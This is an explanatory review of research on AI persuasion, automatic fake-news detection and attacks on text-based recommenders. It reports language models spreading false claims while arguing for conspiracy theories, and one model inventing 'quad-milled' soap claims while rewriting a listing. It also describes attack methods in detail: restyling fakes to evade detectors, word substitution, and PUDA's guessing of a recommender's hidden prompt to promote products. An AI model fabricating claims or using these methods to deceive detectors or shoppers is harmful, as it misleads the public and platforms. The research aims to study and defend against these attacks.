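A reader can rate an article as credible without adopting its view, so credibility ratings are weak evidence of persuasion. The largest experiments on persuasion have used conversations. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. Participants rated their agreement with that position on a 100-point scale before and after. On average, the conversations moved them 9.4 points further toward that position than a control group.

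Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight persuasion strategies, including storytelling and moral appeals. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion. Details may therefore matter more when many of them seem to support a conclusion than they do in a single sentence of trivia.

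The models became less accurate as they supplied more claims. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions moved opinion by 15.9 points. Those conversations contained about 22 checkable claims each, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate. Across all conditions, conversations averaged fewer than six claims, of which 16% were inaccurate.

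The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use facts. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. But in the wider data, after accounting for the total number of claims, they also found no sign that more false claims made a model more persuasive. A model that makes many claims may simply get more of them wrong.

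Most political opinions are not true or false, so these results don't show whether a model can make people believe a falsehood. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) gives more direct evidence. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points out of 100 when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.9 when it argued against, and the difference in size could be due to chance. People who heard the case for the theory also rated the model's arguments as stronger and said they had learned more new information than people who heard the case against.

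When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, its effect when promoting a theory fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when arguing against one hardly changed. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the model ended up arguing against the theory. When it still promoted the theory, it often used true statements selectively or out of context, so a fact-checker who examined the argument sentence by sentence might find nothing to correct.

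In a later experiment with newer models, the least truthful model was not the most persuasive. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, and 41% of its claims were false. Gemini 3 Pro raised belief by 16.1 points, and 89% of its claims were false. The two models differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of lying, but it is consistent with the finding that fabrication did not increase persuasion in the political conversations.

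The new beliefs were not firmly fixed. In the first experiment, a second conversation that corrected the false claims brought belief below where it had started. But that correction came immediately, and readers of a fake story seldom get one so soon. People were also reluctant to share what they had come to believe. After a model argued for a theory, participants were at most about nine percentage points more likely to say they would share a post supporting it, though the increase was not statistically reliable for any of the four models. After a model argued against the theory, their stated willingness to share such a post fell by much more.

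### From conversations to articles

Hackenburg and colleagues compared conversations directly with written text by giving some participants a 200-word persuasive message to read instead. The conversations were 41% more persuasive with GPT-4o (2.9 points) and 52% more persuasive with GPT-4.5 (3.6 points). The written messages therefore moved opinion by about 7 points, roughly two-thirds as much as the conversations. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so part of their advantage may come from containing more material rather than from the exchange itself.

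An article can therefore persuade, and it probably benefits from including many apparent facts, as a conversation does. The size of the effect is harder to infer for fake news. The written messages openly argued for a political position, whereas a fake news story claims to report events. Costello and colleagues did not test a written version of their conspiracy arguments. Both teams also studied people who had agreed to take part and had a reason to pay attention. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have a long, fact-filled political discussion with a machine outside a survey. Reading an article takes less time, so a forger might reach many more people with one, even if it persuades each of them less.

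## Why do automatic fake-news detectors miss them?

A fake-news detector can examine a story's writing style and check whether its details agree with one another. A detector built on a language model can compare the story with facts the model learned in training, and some detectors search for outside evidence. A platform can also consider who published the story and who shared it.

Rewriting a false story with an LLM mainly changes its style. It can also remove details that a detector could check, as when ChatGPT cut the names of three states from the horse-meat story. Rewriting can't change what other sources report or who shared the story, but a story has no sharing history in its first minutes online, and perhaps nobody has investigated it yet.

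Many detectors in this research use only an article's text. Researchers take a general language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, both small by current standards, and train it further on articles labelled real or fake. The labels don't include the reason an article is false, so the model learns whatever patterns best separate the two groups, and style is often the easiest pattern to find.

### One shortcut, two opposite errors

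In *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) trained ten fake-news detectors on real news, fake news by people and fake news by ChatGPT. On celebrity news, the larger version of RoBERTa caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's fakes but only 78.0% of the human-written ones. When Su and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase real articles, the same detector classified only 24.2% of them as real. Every machine-written article in its training data had been fake, so it had learned to treat machine wording as a sign of falsehood.

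Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, found detectors making the opposite mistake. They tested 13 detectors on three collections of news, then had GPT-3.5 rewrite the test articles. It gave the fakes the style of CNN and the real stories the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. They measured the damage with the F1 score, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that really are fake:

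F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They also calculated this score with real news as the target and averaged the two. RoBERTa's average fell from 87.4% to 76.2% on political news, and from 82.1% to 52.5% on LUN, a collection whose fakes include satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The largest fall was 38 points, for a Llama 2 model with no special training for the task. RoBERTa's average fell only 3 points on celebrity news, which fits Chen and Shu's finding that a more credible style made little difference to false celebrity stories.

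This test is harsher than a real attack, because a forger can restyle fake stories but has no control over the real ones. A detector that judged by style alone would have got every article in the test wrong. The lower scores reflect both missed fakes and true stories in tabloid prose that were wrongly flagged as fake.

Both results occur because the detectors judged truth by wording, and their training data determined which wording counted as suspicious. If only the fakes in training were machine-written, a detector learns to flag machine prose, and a human-written fake is more likely to pass because it reads like the real news. If the real articles came from reputable outlets and the fakes from sensational ones, the detector classifies newsroom prose as real, so a fake rewritten in that style gets through. An LLM rewrite can therefore make a false story easier or harder to catch, depending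 on the detector's training data.

In the follow-up where one detector missed nearly all machine-written fakes, Su and colleagues also trained one that caught just 26.2% of human-written fakes. ChatGPT had written all of its fake training articles but only half of its real ones. A detector trained only on human-written news, real and fake, did about equally well on human-written and machine-written fakes. Su and colleagues therefore recommend training only on human-written news when designers can't predict how much of the text a detector checks will be machine-written.

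Even small changes of wording can defeat a trained classifier.

### Training detectors to ignore style

Su and colleagues first tried to remove the shortcut. They measured features such as punctuation and word length, then discarded those that differed between human-written and machine-written fakes. A simple statistical detector then caught 53.9% of human-written fake celebrity stories, up from 47.3%. But its accuracy on human-written real news fell from 77.1% to 71.5%, so the discarded features had also carried some information about whether a story was true.

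Adding ChatGPT's paraphrases of real news to the training data worked better, because machine wording then appeared in both real and fake articles. The larger RoBERTa correctly classified 90.7% of paraphrased real celebrity stories, up from 24.2%, and 84.5% of human-written fakes, up from 78.0%. All ten detectors improved on both measures for celebrity news. The comparison doesn't include human-written real news, so it doesn't show whether the detectors also mislabeled more of those articles as fake.

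To address this, Wu and colleagues train a detector called SheepDog on articles whose style is varied while their content stays the same. An LLM rewrites every training article twice, once in a neutral or professional tone and once in a sensational or emotional one. The detector estimates the probability that each of the three versions is fake. Training penalises a wrong estimate for the original and any difference between that estimate and those for the rewrites. For example, the penalty is large if the detector gives the original a 90% probability of being fake but the polished version only 40%. An LLM also picks reasons why each fake article is false from a fixed list, such as a lack of credible sources, and the detector learns to predict them.

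On the restyled LUN articles, SheepDog scored 85.6%, compared with 52.5% for the RoBERTa model it was built on. Nearly all of the improvement came from the training rewrites. SheepDog scored 53.3% without them and 84.8% without the reasons. It still scored 81.9% when Wu and colleagues used Llama 2 for the training rewrites instead of GPT-3.5, which had also produced the attacks. This suggests that SheepDog had not just learned GPT-3.5's style.

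SheepDog gained less on restyled political news, where its score rose from 76.2% to 81.0%. Both remedies make a detector less likely to rely on a misleading clue, but they don't give it a way to check facts.

### Stories that are mostly true

Ignoring style helps even less with a mixed-truth story, because most of its content is accurate. In *Many Ways to Be Fake*, Wang, Koneru and colleagues (2026) built MANYFAKE, a collection of 6,798 fake articles, to measure how well detectors handle different kinds of falsehood. They modelled it on the methods people had used in the Penn State competition.

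They began with 4,000 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked, half true and half false, and collected the site's background material on each. GPT-5-mini wrote most of the first drafts. For some, it expanded a false claim into a story or invented a story on a given topic. For others, it started from a true claim and altered a detail, invented surrounding facts or attached background from a different story. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote others by imitating existing news articles.

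A smaller model then revised each draft by citing invented authorities, adding context, adding true facts or making the style more journalistic. It revised half of the articles one to three times. For the other half, it produced three revised versions and kept the one it rated most convincing.

One article reports that the Three Stooges performed slapstick during halftime at the first Super Bowl. It gives the correct date and stadium, and names two marching bands that really performed. It also cites a "National Archive of Live Entertainment", which appears to be invented. A reader or program that checked only the date, stadium and bands would find nothing wrong.

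Wang and colleagues asked language models to judge from the text alone whether each article was real or fake. The table shows recall on the half that went through rounds of revision. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.1 reasoned before answering, while GPT-4o is an older model without that ability.

| How the story was made | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.1 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statement expanded | 94.7% | 87.6% | 29.2% |
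| Story invented on a topic | 91.5% | 67.4% | 10.4% |
| True claim with invented context | 78.1% | 56.5% | 1.6% |
| Existing article imitated | 74.9% | 63.7% | 12.4% |
| True claim slightly misrepresented | 66.0% | 51.7% | 1.6% |
| True claim in the wrong context | 65.8% | 47.3% | 1.8% |

All three models did worst on stories that started from a true claim. Keeping the most convincing of three versions made these stories even harder to detect, lowering Gemini's recall by another 3 to 8 points.

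The newer models did far better than GPT-4o even without extended reasoning. With minimal reasoning, Gemini caught 55.2% of the slight misrepresentations. More reasoning raised its recall on every type of story, by 3 to 12 points. GPT-5.1, however, improved on three of the six types and got worse on the other three, with the same pattern in both halves of the collection. The figures don't support Wang and colleagues' claim that reasoning helped mainly with obvious fabrications. Gemini gained 10.8 points on slight misrepresentations and only 3.0 on expanded false statements, where it had little room to improve.

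Adding true facts or adjusting the style made fake stories harder to detect than citing invented authorities or adding context did. Wang and colleagues suggest that an invented authority adds another false claim that a detector can catch. In Gemini's summaries of its reasoning, correct verdicts most often rested on factual inconsistencies and wrong names. Added true facts make a story harder to detect because they are consistent with what the model has learned.

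MANYFAKE contains only fakes, so a program that called every article fake would score 100%. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, caught more fakes than GPT-4o in every row of the table. It is unlikely to know more facts than GPT-4o, and may instead call more articles fake. The same tendency may explain at least part of the large gap between GPT-4o and the newer models.

The label "fake" also depends on how a story was made, since nobody checked every finished article. Two researchers reviewed 480 first drafts and found 17 in which the model had corrected the falsehood and 18 that they couldn't confirm as true or false. They then filtered out corrected stories, refusals and admissions of fiction from the collection. But the human review came before the revision stage. If a draft had one slightly wrong detail and the revision added several true facts, the result might be more accurate than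 much ordinary journalism. A careful editor might also have passed some of the third that Gemini missed.

### How often do they flag real news?

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (Lai, 2026) measured how often language models flag real stories as fake, using 1,421 entertainment stories and 379 hard-news stories from GossipCop. GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged 20.9% of the entertainment stories and 12.1% of the hard news. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrongly flagged 17.5% and 7.4%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash flagged no more than 1.5% of either.

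Gemini's result makes it less likely that its high recall on MANYFAKE came from labelling everything fake. But the two tests used different articles and instructions. GossipCop's stories are also several years older than these models, so Gemini may have labelled the real ones correctly because they were in its training data.

Lai also tested whether style caused the false alarms by having DeepSeek rewrite 50 of the entertainment stories as hard news. GPT-5.2 flagged 32% of the rewrites, up from 22% of the originals, and DeepSeek flagged 10% of both. Current models may therefore depend less on style than the older classifiers did. But the test is weak evidence, because the rewrites were 40% shorter and kept only about half of the names, which could itself have led the models to flag them. In a sample of 85 false alarms, the models often treated claims about private life as impossible to verify,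 or treated celebrity journalism in general as unreliable.

False alarms are much more common with recent news. In *One Fabrication Is Enough*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.3 Flash on news from 2026, which was too recent for the models to know from training. They showed the models one passage at a time, gave the date and asked whether the passage was fabricated. On average, the models flagged 97.9% of invented articles, but also 45.7% of genuine passages. The false-positive rate ranged from 19.9% for GLM to 68.1% for Claude. If 100 of 10,000 articles were fake, a detector with the average rates would catch about 98 of the fakes and flag about 4,500 genuine articles.

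Gemini 3.7 Flash flagged 53.3% of the genuine passages, while its predecessor had flagged about 1% of Lai's real stories. The age of the news is probably the main reason for the gap, although the instructions and the length of the texts also differed. A model can recognise an old story, but a real event that happened after its training is as unfamiliar to it as an invented one.

The models could still pick out the more suspicious passages. When Zhang and Stadie specified that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, the models identified it 94% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. They had difficulty deciding how suspicious a passage had to be before they called it fake. Nobody can give a detector on a live platform this hint, because nobody knows how many incoming stories are false.

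Most of that advantage disappeared when Zhang and Stadie altered a single fact in each of 46 genuine articles. Three of the models, used as a filter, removed 99.7% of wholly invented articles but only 34.8% of the altered ones. They also removed 34.2% of untouched genuine passages. The similar rates for altered and genuine text suggest that the filter wasn't detecting the alteration at all.

### Checking a story against evidence

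A detector can look up an event that its underlying model has never encountered. In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) measured how much this helps as evidence accumulates. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a model write 4,392 claims about them, which people then checked. The claims were split roughly evenly among true, false and ambiguous. The evidence consisted of dated headlines and the names of their sources.

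GPT-5.1 classified 51.9% of the claims correctly using evidence from at least three days before the event, compared with about 33% for guessing. Its accuracy rose to 78.6% with evidence up to the day of the event, and to 81.0% with evidence up to three days after. Most of the improvement therefore came as soon as reports existed. A false story about an event that no other outlet has covered could stay hard to classify for much longer.

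A good detector should indicate when evidence is missing. Xu and colleagues also scored the models on whether their answers matched what the available evidence could support. Before the event, the right answer was "ambiguous" for 84% of the claims. Always answering "ambiguous" would therefore have been 84% accurate, and none of the 18 models did that well. GPT-5.2 reached 80.7%, but Llama 3.3 70B scored only 23.7% because it kept giving definite verdicts.

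This is a fairly easy test of evidence-based checking. The model that wrote the claims was given the same evidence that the detectors later received, so the evidence was likely to be relevant. In practice, a detector has to find its own evidence.

*Verify as You Go* (2026) describes a browser extension in which GPT-4 searches for evidence, then refines its query and searches again. The extension had F1 scores between 0.83 and 0.87 on two collections of political claims, PolitiFact and LIAR, higher than the older systems it was compared with. Both collections draw on verdicts that the fact-checking site PolitiFact has already published, so unless the system excludes those pages, its searches may find the verdict, which they could not do for a new false story that nobody has checked yet.

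*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (2025) reports less encouraging results for open-ended search, based on tests of reasoning and web-search models on 6,153 PolitiFact claims. The models still needed relevant background that someone had selected for them. Web access was not enough, because the system also had to find the right pages and interpret them correctly.

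Each claim in PolitiFact and LiveFact is a single statement, whereas a mixed-truth article may contain dozens. An evidence-based detector has to break the article into statements, decide which ones matter and look each of them up, which helps to explain why Huang and colleagues found checking so much more expensive than writing. The false detail may also be one that no other source mentions. For example, a search would probably find no evidence for or against the unnamed insiders in the altered South African police story.

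## How can rewriting a product's description raise its place in recommendations?

A text-aware recommender estimates whether an item suits a user, partly from words the seller chose. Unlike a fake-news detector, it is not built to assess whether those words are true. A seller can therefore try to raise an item's place by editing its listing. Honest sellers do this all the time, so an edit is not suspicious by itself.

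### What the seller wants and has to know

Let f(u, t) be the score that a recommender gives an item with text t for user u. The seller looks for a new text t′ that achieves the following:

maximise (1/|U|) × Σ f(u, t′), summed over all users u in U, while sim(t, t′) ≥ τ

The first part is the average score over all |U| users. The condition keeps the new text close to the old one. Here, sim measures similarity, usually between the two texts' embeddings, and τ is the lowest similarity the seller accepts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) pursue roughly this goal in *Stealthy Attack on Large Language Model based Recommendation*.

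A higher average score doesn't guarantee more exposure. An item that climbs from 3,000th to 500th place on every user's list is still outside every user's top 50.

The seller would need to know the function f to solve the problem exactly, but platforms keep it secret. Each attack therefore uses some substitute for that knowledge. In Zhang and colleagues' attack, the seller swaps words in a title and observes the effect of each swap. In ATR, the attack by Oh and colleagues, the seller trains a language model to write descriptions that rank well. TextSimu, which Wang and colleagues present in *ID-Free Not Risk-Free*, imitates the descriptions of popular products. PUDA, the attack in *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems*, combines new titles with fake users.

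| Attack | Text changed | When the new text arrives | What the seller can learn | Items promoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided word substitution (2024) | Titles | After the recommender's training | How each trial change affects exposure | A random 10% |
| ATR (2024) | Descriptions, up to 100 words | After training | Everything, or enough to build an imitation | A random 1% |
| TextSimu (2025) | Titles and descriptions | Before training | What popular items say, and the results of a few tests | Unpopular items |
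| PUDA (2026) | Titles | Before retraining | A fifth of the purchase data, and a limited number of recommendations | Five of the least popular |

### Changing a few words in a title

Zhang and colleagues worked with three collections of Amazon products. Their main target was Recformer, a recommender that represents each item as a string of words and can rank a whole catalogue. They had ChatGPT rewrite titles to make them more attractive, but gave it no information about the recommender. They also tried TextFooler, an older method for fooling text classifiers. It finds the words that affect the result most, tries replacing them with near-synonyms and keeps the replacements that help. In this case, they scored each replacement by the item's exposure.

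The table shows exposure in users' top 50, with the perplexity of the titles in brackets.

| Products | Original titles | ChatGPT rewrite | Guided word substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sports | 0.28% (2,159) | 0.29% (1,771) | 1.55% (2,071) |
| Beauty | 0.46% (612) | 0.58% (502) | 2.84% (961) |
| Toys | 0.44% (4,060) | 0.55% (1,967) | 2.23% (3,702) |

Exposure starts below 0.5% because each list has only 50 places. In a catalogue of 12,101 beauty products, the average product can appear on only 50/12,101 of the lists, or 0.41%. Guided substitution raised exposure by 409% to 520%, a large gain for a seller, but the average promoted product still appeared on fewer than 3% of the lists.

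ChatGPT's rewrites raised exposure by only 4% to 27%, and even that gain is doubtful because it came from a version of Recformer that had not been trained on the purchase data from these collections. After Zhang and colleagues trained it on that data, as a shop probably would, ChatGPT's titles raised exposure by 0.8% for sports goods and lowered it by 18% for beauty products and 9% for toys. Guided substitution still raised exposure by 303% to 337%. On two other recommenders, which estimate how likely a user is to want an item, ChatGPT's titles changed the average estimate by −4% to +8%.

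Padding titles with praise was no better. When Zhang and colleagues added words such as "good" and "fantastic" to the end of titles, exposure fell by about 15% for sports and beauty products and did not change for toys. The seller in Oh and colleagues' example, who fills a sunscreen listing with superlatives, might put off shoppers without gaining any exposure.

Stronger attacks tended to produce less natural titles. ChatGPT's titles were more predictable than the originals in all three collections, so they probably looked the most natural, but they promoted the products least. Two other guided methods promoted products far more but produced much stranger text. One, which takes replacement words from a language model's guesses, raised the perplexity (a measure of unpredictability) of toy titles from 4,060 to 10,363. The other, which introduces typing errors such as "Little ePople", raised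 it to 8,581.

Perplexity doesn't measure whether a title still describes the product, so TextFooler can seem to escape this trade-off. Its titles for sports goods and toys were slightly more predictable than the originals. But it turned "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Smart Tablet" into "Fisher-Price Fun-2-Learn Canny Table", which raised the product's exposure from 0.8% to 7.7%. A shopper would think the title was a mistake or the product was furniture. ChatGPT's version, "Interactive Learning Tablet for Kids", reads well and reached 3.4% exposure, but it leaves out the brand name.

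An effective rewrite can read naturally. For one conditioner, TextFooler changed only the word "Nutrition" in "Healthy Hair Nutrition" to "Nourishment", and exposure rose from 3.2% to 14.4%. Few shoppers would notice the difference, but it evidently affected the recommender's ranking, and the seller could find it only by trial and error.

TextFooler needed about 104 trials for the average beauty product. In each trial, Zhang and colleagues measured the product's exposure across a random tenth of the users, or about 2,200 people, so testing one title took about 230,000 recommendation lists. A real seller doesn't see other people's lists. A seller who changed the title once a day and tracked views would need more than three months for 104 trials, and ordinary changes in traffic would make the results harder to interpret. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that querying a large commercial recommender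 this often would be difficult.

Titles tuned on one recommender may not help a seller on another. Titles that TextFooler had tuned on TALLRec, another recommender in the study, lowered products' exposure on Recformer, for example from 0.14% to 0.04% for beauty products. Zhang and colleagues found that tuned titles worked on a second recommender only when both recommenders used the same underlying language model. A seller would therefore have to know, or guess, which model the platform uses.

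Shilling attacks, which add fake users, barely raised products' exposure in the same study. The best of four methods raised the exposure of sports goods from 0.289% to 0.299%, and all four lowered it for beauty products. Even adding 1,000 fake users to 19,412 real ones raised the exposure of toys only from 0.42% to 0.48%. The fake users also made the recommendations about 7% worse by a standard measure of ranking quality, which could alert the platform.

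### Training a model to write for the recommender

Guided substitution has to search again for every title. ATR instead trains a language model once, after which it can rewrite any number of descriptions. In the strongest version, Oh and colleagues used OPT-350M, a small open model. They first trained it on descriptions from the shop, so that it learned to write like other sellers. They then added a penalty for ranking poorly, which for each user and promoted item is:

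penalty = max(best − target + margin, 0)

Here "best" is the highest score the recommender gives any item for that user, "target" is the promoted item's score, and "margin" is a small constant. If a user's best item scores 4.9, the promoted item scores 4.3 and the margin is 0.01, the penalty is 0.61. The penalty falls as the promoted item's score rises, and reaches zero once the item leads by the margin. After that, distorting the text further doesn't reduce the penalty for this user. Training combines this penalty with the usual penalty for predicting words badly, which keeps the prose close to ordinary product language.

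Calculating the penalty requires access to the recommender's workings. The platform has that access and could run the attack to test its own system. An outside seller would first have to build an imitation of the recommender by submitting fake user histories and recording what it returns. ATR doesn't need fake users to promote an item, but the seller may need thousands of them to build this imitation. Oh and colleagues give an example budget of 5,000 fake users making up to 50 requests each, or at most 250,000 requests. They also assume that the seller knows whether the recommender uses the order in which users chose items.

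A version that needs less computation avoids training a large model. Instead, it gives the large model a few of the small model's successful descriptions and has it write a new one in the same style.

Oh and colleagues tested four recommenders on Amazon books. The table shows the average rank of the promoted books, where a lower number means a place nearer the top of the recommendations.

| Recommender | Original text | GPT-4, no feedback | ATR, full access | ATR, imitation | ATR, examples only |
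|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HybridMF | 543 | 579 | 366 | 385 | 536 |
| UniSRec | 552 | 523 | 395 | 457 | 433 |
| AMR | 549 | 543 | 497 | 529 | 526 |
| FDSA | 550 | 550 | 515 | 540 | 535 |

Without feedback, GPT-4 improved the average rank by at most 29 places, and on HybridMF it worsened it by 37. It did better with electronics, moving items from 872nd to 761st place, but ATR with full access moved them to 540th. A more recent test on news headlines also suggests that fluent rewriting alone achieves little. In *PACT* (Chen, Mo and colleagues, 2026), plain rewriting by Google's Gemma 4 improved a headline's rank in 50% to 51% of cases, compared with 52% to 61% for models trained on feedback from the recommender.

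The attack's success also depended on the recommender. FDSA relies heavily on item numbers, so new wording could change its rankings only a little. On AMR, the books climbed 52 places on average, but they moved up in the middle of the list, where few people look. Their share of the top 20 places fell slightly, from 9.1% to 9.0%.

These ranks probably overstate what a seller would gain in a full catalogue. The promoted books made up 1% of the catalogue, yet with their original descriptions they already held between 9% and 11% of the top 20 places on all four recommenders. The most likely explanation is that each test ranked them within a shortlist of perhaps a thousand books, where a high rank is much easier to reach than among ten thousand. A shortlist of that size is also consistent with a starting rank of around 550.

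Oh and colleagues also found a trade-off between how fluent a rewritten description is and how much it raises a product's rank. The version that imitates examples wrote the most predictable text, and on HybridMF it barely improved the average rank. On UniSRec, though, it outperformed the version that relied on an imitation recommender, so fluent text isn't always less effective. Its bigger problem was accuracy. Oh and colleagues report that it often wrote descriptions unrelated to the product, and in one case it turned a book's author into the book's main character.

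To test realism, five people each compared 20 sets of three descriptions: the original, one by ATR's trained model and one by GPT-2, an older language model. They judged ATR's the most realistic 32 times and GPT-2's 9 times, which Oh and colleagues present as a success for ATR. If the raters chose one description from every set, they chose the original the other 59 times, so ATR's text sometimes seemed more realistic than the real description but usually did not.

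### Imitating popular products

TextSimu needs less information from the platform than ATR, because anyone can see which products are popular and read their descriptions. Wang and colleagues reasoned that these descriptions contain qualities that both the recommender and its users favour. TextSimu finds popular products similar to the seller's and picks out the words that recur in their descriptions. Several copies of a language model, each given a different personality, then rewrite the seller's description in that style. They revise their joint version based on a limited number of tests that check whether the recommender shows the product more often.

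Wang and colleagues altered the text of unpopular items, then trained the recommender on data that included the changes. On Recformer with beauty products, items altered with TextSimu appeared in 7.4% of users' top 50 lists, compared with 5.9% for ATR and 0.12% for TextFooler. Wang and colleagues concluded from TextFooler's result that small changes of wording are almost useless against recommenders.

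TextSimu doesn't need a powerful language model. Wang and colleagues normally used GPT-4o mini, but the attack still reached 6.4% of lists with Gemma-2B, a very small open model, and 8.6% with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. The size of the catalogue made more difference. Among more than 200,000 office products, the attack reached 0.9% to 1.3% of lists, depending on the recommender.

An example shows where some of the gain may come from. The seller's product was a three-pack of Suave lavender soap with aloe vera and vitamin E. The most similar popular product was a French soap whose description emphasized craftsmanship and called the soap "quad-milled", meaning ground four times to make it smoother. The final description of the Suave soap claimed that each "premium" bar was "meticulously handcrafted" and went through "a precise quad-milling process". Nothing in the original description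 supported these claims, and the model had copied the quad-milling from the description of the French soap.

TextSimu also worked better with fake users, which raised its exposure on Recformer from 7.4% to about 10%. This doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' poor results for shilling, because fake users may be more useful once the text already makes the recommender rank the product higher.

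### Attacking a recommender the seller can't inspect

PUDA attacks a recommender that is itself an LLM. The recommender receives a user's history as text, along with written instructions that the platform keeps secret. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* argues that earlier attacks assumed too much access to such systems. PUDA uses another LLM to guess the instructions, tests the guesses against users' public choices, and uses the best guess to train a smaller imitation of the recommender. The imitation indicates which kinds of titles the real system favours. An LLM rewrites the promoted items' titles to match, and fake users, numbering 2% of the real ones, then link the promoted items with popular ones.

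For beauty products, PUDA nearly tripled the hit ratio in the top 50, but only from 0.032% to 0.093%. If that ratio covers all 40,226 users, the attack used roughly 800 fake accounts to reach about 37 people instead of 13. In a catalogue of 54,542 products, the average item appears on about 0.092% of lists, so PUDA raised some of the least popular products to about average visibility at best.

Results were similar on the other two datasets. The hit ratio roughly doubled among video games on Steam, from 0.084% to 0.164%. It rose from zero to 0.066% among books on Goodreads, or about four readers out of 6,031. A crude method that only inserts punctuation into titles did equally well on Goodreads without any fake users.

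These figures suggest that much of the success of earlier attacks may have depended on favourable conditions. They don't show that language-model recommenders are safe, because the experiment used very unpopular items and an imitation with only a fifth of the data. A seller with an average product might gain more.

### Why word substitution works in one study and fails in another

Zhang and colleagues found that swapping a few words in a product's text with TextFooler multiplied its exposure by five or six. Wang and colleagues also used TextFooler on the same recommender with Amazon beauty products, but found almost no effect. Differences in how the two teams used TextFooler explain most of the conflict.

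Zhang and colleagues guided the word-substitution method by choosing each replacement for its effect on exposure. Wang and colleagues appear to have used the ordinary version, which chooses words that mislead a text classifier. They tested the guided version separately, under the name TextRecAttack, and the rewritten items appeared in 2.9% of recommendation lists, compared with the 2.8% Zhang and colleagues had reported. The datasets and items differed, so the close match is partly luck, but the two results leave little reason to think that guided substitution is useless.

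Oh and colleagues' experiments also suggest that rewriting works better when the recommender guides it. Their word-substitution methods instead chose replacements by the effect on a separate program that sorted ratings into high and low. On books, the best of these methods improved the average rank by 30 places, compared with 176 for ATR. On electronics, one of them gained 116 places, so changes made without the recommender's guidance can sometimes help, either by chance or because words that suggest a good rating also suggest a good match.

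The effect of a rewrite may also depend on whether it is made before or after the recommender is trained. Zhang and colleagues changed titles after training, when the recommender's responses were fixed and a search could exploit them. If the altered title is in the training data, the recommender adjusts to it and some of those responses change. The PUDA experiments provide some evidence for this. They used Zhang and colleagues' published code for TextFooler but retrained the recommender on the altered titles, and the hit ratio fell by half for beauty products but rose by a quarter for Steam games. Timing can't explain everything, though, because guided substitution worked reasonably well in Wang and colleagues' study, where the text was also added before training.

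The length of the text probably contributes. TextFooler changed between three and four words per item, which can be half of a short title but only a small part of a full description. In Wang and colleagues' test, copying another product's entire text put the item in 0.64% of recommendation lists, five times as many as TextFooler's small changes did, though any shopper could notice the copying.

The choice of items also affects the result. Zhang and colleagues picked theirs at random, so many of them were already close to some users' top 50 and needed to rise only a little to enter it. When they compared the 150 most popular beauty products with the 150 least popular, guided substitution raised exposure by 2.4 percentage points for the popular products and 1.5 for the unpopular ones. Wang and colleagues chose unpopular items that the recommender almost never showed.

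No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so their separate effects are uncertain. How the attacks compare is also uncertain, because each team tested its own attack under conditions it chose. The most consistent result across the studies is that feedback from the recommender helps an attack far more than good writing does.

### When does a persuasive description deceive?

A rewritten description can include false claims even when it must stay close to the original, because similarity measures compare subjects and wording, not facts. For example, adding a false claim about how a soap was made changes the embedding of its description only slightly.

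PUDA is meant to be stricter, accepting a new title only if its meaning is at least 90% similar to the original's, as measured by embeddings, and, for beauty products, the two titles share at least 70% of their distinct words. One example turns "Sorme Water Proof Eyebrow Pencil Soft Gray" into "Sorme Eyebrow Pencil - Waterproof, Long-Wearing Soft Gray, 0.04 oz". The new title is clearer and may be accurate, but "long-wearing" and the weight are new, and the similarity test could not check whether they are true. The titles share only about five of eleven distinct words, well below the 70% minimum. PUDA uses the best attempt when none passes, which may be why it accepted this title.

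Oh and colleagues state that invented details matter less to an attacker, whose main aim is a higher rank. A real seller has more reason to avoid them, since a buyer may return a product that doesn't match its description or leave an angry review. None of these experiments includes returns or reviews, so they leave out one of the main reasons sellers describe their products honestly.

A description can also be true and still distort the recommender's ranking. The clearest case is the conditioner whose title uses "nourishment" instead of "nutrition". Shoppers learn the same thing from either word, but with "nourishment" the product appears on more than four times as many lists. The recommender should not treat the two words so differently, and a seller who tries a hundred words and keeps the one that shifts the ranking is exploiting that fault, even if nobody who reads the title is deceived.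 This differs from ordinary copywriting because copywriters choose words for their effect on people.

A better description can also legitimately raise a product's rank. If a seller forgot to mention that an eyebrow pencil is waterproof, adding this should help people who want a waterproof one find it, because the recommender has better information about the same product. A rise in exposure is therefore not by itself evidence of manipulation.

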